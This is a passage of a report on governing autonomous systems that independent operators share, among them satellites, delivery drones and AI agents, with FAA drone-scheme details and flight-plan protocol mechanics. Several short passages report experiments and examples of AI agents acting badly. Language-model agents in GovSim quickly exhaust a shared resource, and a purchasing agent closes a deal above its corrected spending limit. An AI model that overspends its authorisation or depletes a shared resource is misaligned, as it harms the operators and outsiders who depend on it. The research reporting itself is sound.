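# Overseeing high-stakes autonomous systems shared by independent operators

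## Why independent operators of autonomous systems need joint oversight

When several organisations run their own machines in a space or network they all depend on, joint oversight lets them monitor the combined result and correct or stop it. They need this because no one controls the whole system. Even if each organisation carefully builds, tests and supervises its own machines, those machines can still collide, crowd the same resource or set off each other's emergency responses.

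An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a satellite that computes and flies its own avoidance manoeuvre or a program that buys and sells shares. Its operator is the organisation that runs it and answers for it. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025), a NASA study of aircraft that keep their own distance from other traffic, distinguishes authority (the right to decide) from responsibility (the obligation to see a task through) and accountability (the obligation to answer for acting or failing to act). According to the study, an operator can delegate authority and responsibility to a fully automated system, but accountability has to stay with people, individually or as an organisation.

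Machines that belong to different operators interact through a shared interface, which consists of agreed messages, data formats, meanings and timings. Operators must agree on meanings as well as formats, since two aircraft can exchange well-formed altitudes while one measures from sea level and the other from the ground. A protocol is the set of rules for which messages each side sends, in what order, and what it must do on receiving them. Operators often also rely on a shared service that carries or checks their messages, such as a database of planned flights.

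### Oversight and control

Oversight means watching a system well enough to understand what it does, with the power to correct or stop it. Control means determining what the system does, either in advance, through limits that engineers build into the machine, or in the moment, through a human operator. The two are separate in most modern jet engines. A computer sets the fuel flow and power output according to rules that engineers chose before the aircraft flew, and the pilot has no manual override. Other people oversee the engines by reading their records, and they ground the fleet if they notice a pattern of faults.

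Sources differ on whether oversight must include the power to intervene. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) limits control to operational measures before or during a system's operation and places oversight after the event or at the level of policy, so oversight can consist of observation alone. It adds that oversight meant to prevent a failure requires some means of control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, includes the ability to intervene in its definition of oversight. This second definition is more useful for a system with several operators, because a committee that can watch a chain of failures but not stop any of them does little for the people affected.

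A system is high-stakes when its failures cause severe harm, leave little time to intervene, and affect people who had no part in running it. Each condition rules out a simpler way of managing the system. After-the-fact review works tolerably well for fraud because a bank can often reverse the payment even if it discovers the fraud late, but no one can reverse a mid-air collision. When time is short, a person who must first understand the situation will act too late, so the operators have to settle in advance what the machines will do. When the harm falls on outsiders, an agreement that suits every operator may still be a bad one.

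### The settings

Air traffic controllers keep many aircraft apart, while other pilots look out of the window to avoid traffic. Onboard collision-avoidance equipment is a last resort. NASA's Digital Flight concept, which Lacher and colleagues examine, would let automated systems keep aircraft apart and make the operator accountable for the result.

Drone companies fly small aircraft at low altitude, and some want a small team of remote pilots to supervise a larger number of flights at once. Their systems exchange planned routes through shared services, so operators can resolve many conflicts before take-off.

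Satellites from many countries and companies cross paths in low orbit. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its Starlink internet satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026. This count reflects SpaceX's caution as well as the risk of collision, because the company moves a satellite when the chance of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry norm is 1 in 10,000.

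In electronic markets, competing firms' trading programs send orders to the same exchanges faster than a person can read them. When one program sells, it lowers the price, which can trigger another program to sell. Savers who placed no order that day can bear part of the loss.

An electricity grid connects power stations, wind farms and batteries owned by different companies, and supply has to match demand at every moment. Equipment disconnects automatically when conditions move outside its safe range, and each disconnection shifts the burden onto the equipment still connected.

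An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Agents from different companies are beginning to interact, though Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Most knowledge of these interactions therefore comes from experiments, whereas the other settings have much longer operating histories.

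### Two machines that must avoid each other

A very small model shows why good machines are not enough. Two machines approach each other, and exactly one should move. If neither moves, they collide. If both move, they may swerve into the same gap. Both have detected the danger correctly, both follow the same instructions, and they exchange no messages. Suppose each moves with probability p, independently of the other. The first can move while the second holds, or the reverse, and each of those outcomes has probability p(1 − p). So

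P(exactly one moves) = 2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)².

In the second form, the subtracted term is never negative, so the probability never exceeds one half and reaches it only at p = 0.5.

| p | Exactly one moves | Both move | Neither moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

An engineer who tests a single machine against a drifting piece of debris will rightly rate p = 0.9 (the second row) far above p = 0.5, because debris never moves out of the way. But when that machine meets its twin, the pair fails 82 times in 100. Cases like this are why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises testing for behaviour that emerges between agents even after each has passed its own safety evaluation.

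If the machines can see that their first attempt failed and still have room, they can try again. At p = 0.5, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1/2)^k, so ten attempts bring it down to 1 in 1,024. That is low enough for many everyday systems, but a fleet with 200,000 such encounters in half a year would still fail about 195 times, even if it had time for ten attempts at every encounter.

The ceiling extends beyond two machines and two actions. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for any number of agents that choose independently from the same probabilities. Two agents choosing among eight targets pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. Their chance of clearing all eight in four steps without a clash is at most 0.27. These bounds depend only on the number of agents and the number of targets, so they hold for any language model and any shared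 prompt.

The solution is to make the machines behave differently. If the first moves with probability p and the second with probability q, the probability that exactly one moves is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which equals 1 only when one machine always moves and the other never does. A rule set in advance can assign these roles. NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with SpaceX, which Via Satellite (2021) reported shortly after its publication, assigns the avoidance manoeuvre to Starlink and commits NASA to hold its course, so that the two do not "inadvertently maneuver into one another". The rule has to specify what each machine does. When Yuan and colleagues only named one agent Leader and the other Follower, without assigning targets to either, and switched off the model's randomness, the pair completed none of the tasks that required them to split up.

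A message lets one side announce that it is moving so that the other can hold, which helps when no rule exists or when the machine that ought to move has lost its thrusters. But two identical machines may announce at the same instant. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a standard fix in which each side generates a string of random bits, they exchange strings, and a fixed ordering decides between them. With twenty bits, two machines tie less than once in a million encounters. The randomness has to be private. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that a random value everyone receives leaves the machines as alike as before, and that private values can still coincide, so the machines also need a way to detect ties. The fix therefore still depends on a prior rule, the ordering, and on a channel that works at the moment of danger.

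### How far the model holds for AI agents

The model leaves out the fact that real agents reason about one another. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had two copies of the same language model play single-round games without communicating. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the baseline for independent play in nearly all of the games. Several smaller open models came close to the worst possible result in games where the copies had to choose differently. The stronger models' results are an exception to the one-half ceiling, but an unreliable one. The experimenters labelled the copies Player 1 and Player 2, which probably gave the stronger models something to base a rule on, and told each copy that its counterpart was the same model. Operators who buy from different suppliers can't count on either condition.

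Independent agents can waste shared capacity even when they all have the same accurate information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to finish on either of two simulated servers. In the deciding round, nine jobs remained, and one server could take six and the other two. Every agent saw the same true record that the larger server had recovered from a failure. With four of the five models, the agents sent nearly every job to that server, and about six jobs finished although the two servers could have handled eight. If the nine agents had each chosen a server independently at random, with the best possible odds, an average of 7.40 jobs would have finished.

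Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. When the agents in a group received different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both averaged 7.25 completed jobs. When the whole group received the same number, they averaged 5.12 and 5.50, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing the larger server whatever number it received. A difference between agents helps only if the agents act on it, so operators who want to rely on such a difference would do better to write down how the agents should use it.

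Letting agents talk freely recovers part of the value lost when each user has a separate agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several users their own agent and made the agents share a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents reached 7% of the best achievable value when they could not talk and 30% when they could, while a single agent serving all the users reached 64%. Even when the agents could talk, none of them was responsible for ranking the jobs. In a second task, agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline. Teams given a common priority order and a leader reached 97% of the best plan, compared with 92% for the single Opus 5 agent, and Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order and no leader. The comparisons in this second task rest on few runs, but they matter because competing companies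 can agree on an order of priority, while they will rarely hand everything to one coordinator.

### What an operator cannot settle alone

Operators in a shared system therefore have to decide what they must tell one another, who must act, and who pays when something fails. An operator cannot settle these questions through its own controls, however good, because it sees only its own records and can stop only its own machines.

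Radar tracking shows another satellite's present path, but only its operator can supply the manoeuvres it has planned. SpaceX reports that many spacecraft on the site operators use to exchange this information have no predicted path, that some operators upload theirs too late to check, and that some published paths are physically impossible. SpaceX wants regulators to impose reporting duties on its competitors, so it has an interest in reporting these problems. But any operator would face the same dependence, because even the best avoidance software in orbit relies on what other operators choose to publish.

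The duty to act is a harder problem, because even a willing operator cannot solve it by adjusting its own machine. In the two-machine model, an operator that sets its machine always to move succeeds with probability 1 − q, where q is the other machine's tendency to move. Moving is the right choice if q is 0.1, but if q is 0.9 it succeeds only one time in ten, and holding still would be far better. The correct setting therefore depends on the other operator's software, and if both operators guess and adjust at once, their machines can end up making the same choice again. Gharib, Lollini and colleagues (2020), in *Governance & Autonomy*, distinguish the authority to monitor another system, to warn it and to control it. Without an agreement, an operator can usually monitor a neighbour's machine from outside and perhaps warn it, but cannot control it.

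Deciding who pays after a failure is also difficult, because each operator may be able to correctly show that its own machine did what its designers intended. The fault then lies in how the machines interacted, and no single operator's records cover the whole interaction. Lacher and colleagues distinguish accountability, which serves to improve safety, from liability, the legal obligation to pay for injury or damage, so deciding who is accountable for the system's safety does not determine who pays. The agreement between NASA and SpaceX specifies what data each side supplies and which side moves its spacecraft, but it creates no liability claims beyond those existing law allows.

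## Choosing who makes and enforces the common rules

Operators cannot settle these questions alone, so they have to let someone settle them for everyone. They can place the whole system under one organisation, bind themselves with an agreement, or rely on standards that anyone may adopt or ignore. Reid and colleagues sort AI agents into the same three levels, which they call singular governance, federated governance and open environments. They set the level by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Even companies with an excellent agreement are therefore in an open environment whenever their machines interact with one whose operator has not signed it.

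| Level | Who can act | What trust rests on | What an operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One governing organisation | That organisation, over every machine | Knowing where each machine came from | Independence, if it hands its machines over |
| Federation | Each operator over its own machines, and the federation over what passes between them | The agreement and whoever enforces it | The power to inspect, test or stop the other machines |
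| Open environment | Each operator over its own machines, plus volunteers who build common facilities | Checking each counterpart, or nothing | Any assurance of who the others are, and any authority that can halt them |

### What each level makes possible

Air traffic control in busy airspace is close to the first level, because one organisation can see and instruct every aircraft. A single governor can test the whole combination of systems before it runs and stop it once it is running. It can also allocate scarce capacity well. In the shared-computing experiment described earlier, one agent serving every user achieved about twice as much as separate agents that could communicate. But rivals dislike handing over their plans and customers, and a governor's mistake affects everyone at once. Reid and colleagues also warn that errors can cascade between agents even when one organisation owns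 them all.

A federation exercises control through an agreement and infrastructure. The agreement sets obligations and procedures for resolving disputes, defines shared terms and allocates liability. The infrastructure enforces message formats, verifies identities and monitors for patterns that no member can see alone. Members may write the rules themselves or accept them from a mediator, such as the company that runs a marketplace.

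The biggest loss in a federation is the power to undo actions. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The federation can restore some of this control with a cooling-off period, but that slows every deal.

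Operators have fewer safeguards in open environments. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. A reputation system that counts endorsements is of little use when one owner can supply thousands of them. Identity standards for agents exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. An operator can still limit what its own agent can do and treat every other agent it deals with as hostile. It can also stay out, because deploying in an open environment is the operator's choice, however capable its machines are.

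### A working federation: delivery drones in the United States

In 2023 several delivery companies wanted to fly drones over the same parts of the Dallas area, beyond their pilots' sight and outside air traffic control services. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gave them a reason to cooperate. That year it added collisions between drones to its policy for assessing the risk of drone operations, according to *MAAP*, Unmanned Airspace's summary of a Virginia Tech report on the companies' route-sharing project. Unmanned Airspace also reported that seven operators, including Wing, Zipline and Amazon's Prime Air, started the project with ANRA Technologies, a specialist service provider.

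The companies adapted an existing template for their governance agreement. Unmanned Airspace's *GUTMA releases USS data sharing and governance agreement template* lists the drafters, who worked under the Swiss aviation regulator and included the FAA and many competing companies. Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025) explains that the US agreement covers participation, disputes and the admission of newcomers. An operational committee handles administration and admissions, and a technical committee develops new features. The companies also agreed how to classify and share data and what level of service they owe each other. They let each company decide how far apart drones should stay, as Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace World* reported, so companies with different tolerances for risk can comply.

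According to ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the US government presented to the UN's aviation agency, every service provider that has signed sends a representative to the committees. The FAA and NASA observe, and the committees can invite operators that rely on the services. Pilots of crewed aircraft and residents under the routes are not included, so they depend on the FAA to protect them.

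The FAA did not write the agreement, but it controls much of the benefit of joining. A company needs a waiver or exemption to fly drones beyond its pilots' sight. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* explains that the agency assesses how much a provider's service reduces the risk of collision and issues a letter of acceptance if it is satisfied. An operator that uses the service then receives "safety credit" towards its waiver. Joining is voluntary, but an operator that does not join has to find another way to show that its drones will not hit anyone else's.

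Before the FAA will complete its review, a provider must supply a signed copy of the industry agreement and a passing test report. The provider therefore has to get through an admissions process run by its competitors before the FAA will accept it, and a hostile committee could use that process to keep a rival out. Automated tests make this harder. Zoldi's *Approving UTM Services* quotes Jessica Brightman, an FAA manager, as saying "you pass the test or you don't". Newcomers also get observer status on both committees while they qualify, so they can see how the members treat them.

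By June 2025 twelve providers had signed, and four of them held letters of acceptance. Butterworth-Hayes, in *One year on*, reported no major safety incidents in the first year of the scheme, which the FAA calls an operational evaluation. But according to the same article, regular overlapping commercial flights began only in May 2025, shortly before the anniversary, so the first-year record is limited evidence that the rules prevent collisions in dense traffic. The scheme did show that rivals could agree on rules and connect their systems.

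During the year, however, some providers that were still qualifying missed their required performance, and when their systems failed, other members could not get new flights authorised. Industry participants, who have an interest in the scheme's reputation, described these episodes as very rare and quickly resolved. Refusing new flights is the right response when a service no longer has access to all the plans, but it is also a weakness of the scheme, because the least reliable member can stop all the others from starting new flights.

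The agreement also proved slow to change. Newcomers without an aviation background interpreted the rules differently from the founders, so the members had to update the governance framework regularly, and each update took ninety days. Applicants had sixty days to qualify, plus an automatic thirty-day extension, and some still ran out of time. Ninety days for an update seems reasonable when members dispute which flights deserve priority, but it would be far too long when a fault sends two drones along the same route, so an agreement like this needs a separate emergency procedure.

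### What Parts 108 and 146 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed to replace waivers with general rules. Part 108 would govern operators. It would let them make routine flights below 400 feet without a waiver, using drones of up to 1,320 pounds, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). In return, they would need approval for the area in which they fly, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* adds that they would have to launch from designated sites with controlled access. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) says they would also have to train staff, keep detailed records, adopt cybersecurity measures and have certain personnel pass government security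 checks. Companies with larger aircraft or fleets would need a certificate and additional safety procedures.

Part 146, the companion proposal, would require the companies that run the shared services, which the FAA calls automated data service providers, to obtain FAA certification. Part 108 operators would have to use such a service to compare their planned routes with those of other drones and to check that each flight keeps to its plan. An operator could qualify as its own provider, as several do now. Part 146 would give the FAA direct authority over providers, whereas today it mainly decides whether to give credit for using them.

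A regulation can also bind people who would never join an industry agreement, such as private pilots who share airspace with delivery drones. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that, under the proposal, pilots of crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. This duty would not apply to aircraft that are arriving at or leaving airports, or flying in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

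Neither part was in force in early December 2026. The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, and the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The FAA had already missed an earlier deadline of 2 April, set by an executive order. When the review began, Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the substance of the final rule was not yet public. The duties above are therefore those of the proposal and may change.

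### Voluntary or compulsory membership

Even a small number of non-members leaves a large gap in a federation's coverage. Suppose members fly a share m of all flights, and drones meet at random. An encounter involves two members with probability m², so the share of encounters with at least one non-member is

1 − m².

If the agreement covers 90% of traffic, 19% of encounters still involve an outsider. If it covers 70%, 51% do, so the common rules fully cover fewer than half of all encounters. The actual share involving outsiders depends on where they fly, and would be higher if they crowded the same routes as the members.

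The operators that stay out may also be the ones that most need rules. Careful companies join because they already do most of what the agreement requires, while careless ones save money by refusing. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that an operator that tells its agents to limit their use of shared resources loses out to competitors that do not, so the shared framework has to enforce restraint.

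Still, there is a good case for voluntary membership at the beginning. In Dallas, the companies could start with a small group, find out which rules caused confusion and correct them before anyone else had to comply. Compulsory rules also depend on a government's timetable. The FAA missed its initial September 2024 deadline for publishing its proposal by eleven months. If the delivery companies had waited for Part 108 before coordinating their flights, they would still have been waiting in December 2026.

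The FAA's current policy is between the two, since it rewards membership without requiring it. This approach can work well where a regulator controls something operators need, such as permission to fly. It is much less effective for AI agents on the public internet, because their owners usually don't need anyone's permission to deploy them.

### Ostrom's conditions for managing a common resource

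Low airspace is like a village pasture in that many people use it and each can spoil it for the rest. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified the conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share. Of these, Reid and colleagues pick out monitoring, enforceable limits and graduated sanctions, which are penalties that start small and increase for more serious or repeated offences.

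These conditions support one another. In the Swiss village of Törbel, one of Ostrom's cases, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The limit worked partly because neighbours could easily count cows. A mild first penalty helps because people are willing to impose it, and because someone who broke a rule by mistake has a reason to stay and comply. If expulsion is the only penalty, members tend to overlook all but disastrous violations. Ostrom's other conditions include clear membership, a say for users in changing the rules, cheap ways to resolve disputes, and a government that respects the users' right to organise.

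The US drone scheme meets most of the criteria in that last group. It has a signed membership, committees that can change the rules, a procedure for disputes and the FAA's support. The main reservation is that service providers have guaranteed seats, while operators may need an invitation.

The scheme handles monitoring fairly well. Providers check how closely flights, taken together, keep to their declared plans. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* also requires them to keep their service data for at least 45 days and hand it over within three business days of a request. This data helps the FAA investigate a problem it already suspects, but is less useful for noticing one, because the FAA has to think to request the data while providers still have it.

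The limits apply to individual flights, since each new flight plan has to avoid those already accepted. In its description of the scheme, the FAA promises equitable access to the airspace but mentions no cap on how much of it one company may reserve. This hardly matters early on, but one company could later fill the best routes at dinner time and leave its rivals with nowhere to fly, even if every flight complied with the rules.

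Sanctions look like the weakest part of the scheme. Most of the checks that the FAA and Virginia Tech describe come before a provider starts work: the signature, the tests and the letter of acceptance. After that, the scheme needs a way to respond to a company whose drones stray from their plans twice as often as everyone else's. The committees could first warn the company, then require wider margins around its routes, then cap its flights, and suspend it only if all this failed.

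Ostrom's evidence comes mostly from fairly small communities whose members expected to depend on the same resource, and on one another, for decades. A start-up that hopes to be sold within two years has less reason for restraint, and AI agents may have none unless someone gives them one. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a similar resource. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. So the three conditions look necessary for systems like these, but they may not be enough.

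### Who owns the shared service

Someone also has to run the shared service and decide when the protocol changes. A dominant operator, a government or a foundation can do this, and each has different strengths.

A dominant operator can move fastest, because it has the engineers, the traffic and a direct interest in making the service work. The two main protocols for AI agents each came from a single company that didn't have to wait for a committee. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach tools and data, in November 2024. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to pass tasks to one another, in April 2025. But competitors that build on such a protocol have to worry that the owner will change it to suit its own products. Competitors in a marketplace have the same worry when the company that sets the terms also enters its own agents.

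In June 2025, Google transferred its A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. In December, Anthropic transferred its protocol, MCP, to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and Block. A2A gained a steering committee with seats for several large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. MCP kept its existing maintainers, and the Agentic AI Foundation's board took charge of budgets and new projects but not technical decisions. At the time of the transfer, the two engineers who had created MCP at Anthropic could still veto changes. A prospective user therefore learns more by finding out who can reject a proposed change, and who employs them, than by finding out who legally owns the protocol.

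The argument for a foundation is that no competitor can take the protocol back, and that companies from different countries can accept it more easily than a foreign government. The drone scheme also relies on a foundation. Its shared software and automated tests come from InterUSS, a Linux Foundation project with a governing board, a technical steering committee and two other bodies, according to Unmanned Airspace's *InterUSS Platform governance, quality control protocols for UTM/U-space data exchange detailed*. Companies that can spare engineers for a foundation's work will usually have the most influence over it.

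A foundation also has little power over what people do with a protocol. It can improve the specification, but it cannot fine anyone or shut down a server. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute that found the share of MCP tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent can find such a tool in an open directory that has no review board to remove harmful ones.

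Governments can both make and enforce the common rules, and they can require operators to supply data the operators would rather keep. A government owner can also give small operators the same service as large ones. A government can keep the decisions and leave customer service to private companies, as the FAA does with LAANC, a programme that gives drone pilots automatic permission to enter certain controlled airspace. Under the FAA agreement, the companies deal with the pilots and pass on the permission, but the FAA grants it. The drawback is that a government-owned service depends on budgets and political priorities.

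A 2018 presidential directive gave the US Commerce Department the job of warning civil and commercial satellite operators about close approaches, which the military had been doing. The department's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) began sending warnings to its first users in September 2024. In 2025 the White House proposed to end the programme, arguing that private companies could provide the service. Satellite companies lobbied to keep it, and appropriators in both chambers of Congress backed continued funding. In December 2025 an executive order removed the 2018 directive's commitment to provide basic services free of user fees. An operator that had built its avoidance procedures around TraCSS therefore spent much of 2025 unsure whether the service would survive, and then had to consider that it might have to pay, even though the warnings were no less accurate.

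### Signs of capture and fragmentation

Capture means that one member, or a small group, has bent the common rules to its own advantage. It rarely involves an openly unfair rule, so the other members should look at how decisions turn out. Warning signs include the owner's rivals waiting longer for admission than its partners, proposals from one company's employees succeeding much more often than everyone else's, and the owner's product supporting a change before other members have heard about it. Members can check for these signs if the service publishes each application and proposal with its dates, its outcome and the employers of the people who decided.

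Fragmentation is easier to spot because operators start filing the same plan with two services, or paying for software that translates between versions of what was supposed to be one protocol. Reid and colleagues see this risk in identity systems for AI agents, where suppliers may adopt different standards or implement the same one differently, and no institution has clearly taken on the job of connecting them. Fragmentation can be avoided, as when IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A in 2025.

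Fragmentation is particularly damaging for collision avoidance. If two services each handle half the traffic and exchange no data, half of all random encounters involve one craft from each service, and neither service can detect the conflict. In open software, the usual protection against capture is that unhappy users can copy the code and leave. That may be a reasonable response to a badly run tool protocol, but it protects drone operators less, because leaving a route-sharing service makes them and everyone else less safe. They therefore need votes, appeals and an outside regulator while they stay.

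### A procedure for choosing

1. **List every operator whose machines can meet**, including those unlikely to sign anything. If an outsider could cause a severe failure, an agreement among the others is not enough. Either find an authority that can bind the outsider or keep the machines apart, for instance in reserved airspace or a closed marketplace.

2. **Work out who would be hurt.** Where members would bear the losses themselves and could reverse them, they can reasonably write and enforce their own rules. Where a failure could kill or ruin people outside the agreement, a public authority should be able to approve the rules, see the records and suspend a member. The operators can still do the drafting, as they did for drones, because they know more about the machines.

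3. **Count the operators and consider how fiercely they compete.** Two organisations with few conflicting interests can sign a direct contract, as NASA and SpaceX did. A larger group that trusts one coordinator should use it, since a coordinator can test and stop the whole system. Rivals will probably need a federation, with a neutral body running the admission tests. Once there are dozens of members and newcomers arrive every month, a committee on which everyone sits becomes slow, and certification with an elected board makes more sense.

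4. **Check which jurisdictions are involved.** Within one country, a regulator can make membership compulsory. Across several, a foundation or an international body can hold the common text while each national regulator enforces it at home, and the agreement should name one place to settle disputes. If no government will enforce the rules, treat the system as an open environment. For severe harms, that means limiting what the machine can do there or not deploying it.

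5. **Name who holds each power**: changing the protocol, running the shared service, admitting members and penalising them. A company that competes with the applicants should not control admissions on its own. Whoever runs the service should also have secure funding for at least as long as operators would need to move to another one.

6. **Settle the emergency procedure and the trigger for compulsory membership before the first machine runs.** Someone must be able to suspend a dangerous rule within hours, subject to later review by the members. The trigger can come from the coverage formula above. If operators want both machines to be members in 95% of encounters, the federation needs about 97.5% of the traffic, and if voluntary recruitment stalls below that, they should ask the regulator to require membership.

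## Specifying the shared interface

Whoever makes the common rules has to specify how the machines will interact. The specification has to cover the format of the messages, what each message means, and what happens when one goes wrong. The format is the easiest part because software can check it automatically.

| What to fix | What the operators must settle | Example for a drone flight |
|---|---|---|
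| Identity | Who sent the message, and which object it concerns | A signed credential for the sender and a unique code for the flight |
| Message format | Which fields a message must contain | An outline on the map, a floor, a ceiling, a start and an end |
| Meaning | What each field tells the receiver, or commits the sender to | "Accepted" means registered, which is different from permission to fly |
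| Units | The unit, and the point from which to measure | Metres above a named reference surface |
| Timing | Whose clock applies, and when a message goes out of date | Universal time, with a new version number after every change |
| Uncertainty | How wrong a value could be | The horizontal and vertical accuracy of a reported position |
| Authority to commit | Whether the sender can bind its operator, and up to what limit | A provider may change only the plans it manages |
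| Failure | What each side does when a message is late, wrong or missing | Refuse a new plan until the missing information arrives |

### How drone services share flight plans

The American delivery-drone scheme relies on ASTM's F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), which sets out how competing service providers find conflicts between planned flights. It doesn't cover last-minute avoidance in the air or drones outside the scheme, and it covers crewed aircraft only where someone has marked off the airspace those aircraft will use. Registering a flight takes six steps.

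1. The operator gives its planned route to a service provider. The provider describes the flight as one or more volumes, each with an outline on the map, a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time.
2. The provider asks a shared discovery service which other flights overlap that area and period. The reply lists the flights and the provider that manages each one. The discovery service is a registry that does not store the flight data itself, as *Permissioned Blockchain in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) explains.
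3. The provider contacts each of the other providers for the detailed volumes. Each reply includes a version number, a string of characters that changes whenever the plan changes.
4. The provider compares its own volumes with the others. If it finds no conflict that the regulator forbids, it sends the discovery service an outline of the new plan and all the version numbers it has collected.
5. The discovery service registers the plan only if the list contains the current version number of every relevant flight. If one is missing or out of date, the provider has to fetch the new details and check again.
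6. Once the plan is registered, the provider sends the details to other providers that have asked for news about the area.

The version numbers prevent a provider from registering a flight using old information, but they don't ensure that it compares the current plans correctly. A provider with a fault in its geometry software could collect every version number and still register an overlapping flight, and the discovery service would hold too little detail to detect the overlap.

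### Two flights that cross

Suppose flight A travels east and flight B travels north across A's path. Their providers have declared one volume each, with distances measured from a point on A's route.

| | Flight A | Flight B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west | 0 to 1,200 m | 570 to 630 m | 60 m |
| North–south | −30 to 30 m | −800 to 800 m | 60 m |
| Altitude | 180 to 220 m | 200 to 240 m | 20 m |
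| Time | 12:00 to 12:06 | 12:04 to 12:10 | 2 minutes |

Two ranges, from a₁ to a₂ and from b₁ to b₂, overlap when

max(a₁, b₁) < min(a₂, b₂).

The flights conflict only if all four ranges overlap, as they do here. If A is already registered, B's provider can resolve the conflict by starting B's flight at 12:06, raising its floor to 220 metres or choosing another route. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) points out that the standard lets providers detect conflicts but leaves each provider to choose how to resolve them.

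A's provider could also help by describing A's flight more precisely. At 10 metres per second, A needs two minutes to cover its 1,200 metres, so the six-minute reservation lets it start up to four minutes late. Suppose the provider splits the route into three 400-metre sections and reserves the middle one from 12:00:30 to 12:03:30. A must then clear the crossing before B's period begins, so B can keep its original plan. But A reaches the end of the middle section 80 seconds after it starts, so it can now leave only 130 seconds late. Smaller volumes let more flights use the same airspace, but they also mean that more drones stray outside their plans after a delay or a gust of wind.

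During flight tests in early 2023, most operators had a plan accepted on the first attempt, though one needed six. The FAA attributed the first-attempt acceptances largely to software that showed operators everyone else's plans. The busiest test area had at most 18 operations at once, and the agency warned that people resolving conflicts by hand might struggle as traffic became more complex.

### When many flights need new plans at once

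Two providers can also check the same airspace at the same time. If B's provider registers first, the version numbers that A's provider has collected are no longer complete, so the discovery service rejects A's plan. A's provider has to start again, even if A asked first.

*UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) simulated two providers with 40 planned flights between them and a sudden airspace restriction that forced them to replan all 40. When the new plans arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds because providers kept having to repeat them. Meanwhile, a drone that had strayed from its plan in flight had 60 seconds to get a new one before it had to declare a contingency. The check alone could take almost half of that time, before anyone had calculated a route or sent it to the drone.

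The simulation used one scenario and a simple method that never negotiated or rerouted, so the 30-second figure does not predict how a real network would perform. But the cause is built into the protocol. The faster providers file plans, the more often they invalidate one another's checks. A rule letting airborne drones replan first would help those with the least time to wait.

The same arrangement favors providers with fast connections. In Jessen's simulation, the discovery service always rejected one flight until Jessen slowed the rival provider's connection, and then it sometimes accepted the flight. A company could therefore win airspace from competitors by moving its servers to get a faster connection. ASTM sets no requirements for fairness, though it requires providers to log information that could support future rules. It leaves regulators to decide which flights have priority and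 whether flights of equal priority may overlap. A planned update, *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, would address priority, negotiation and related questions of fairness.

Priority rules also need to cover what the lower-priority flight does. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, requires its software to alert an operator when a high-priority flight conflicts with one already in the air, but the pilot decides how to respond. Other providers need to know whether that pilot must give way or can choose not to.

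### When a drone leaves its volume

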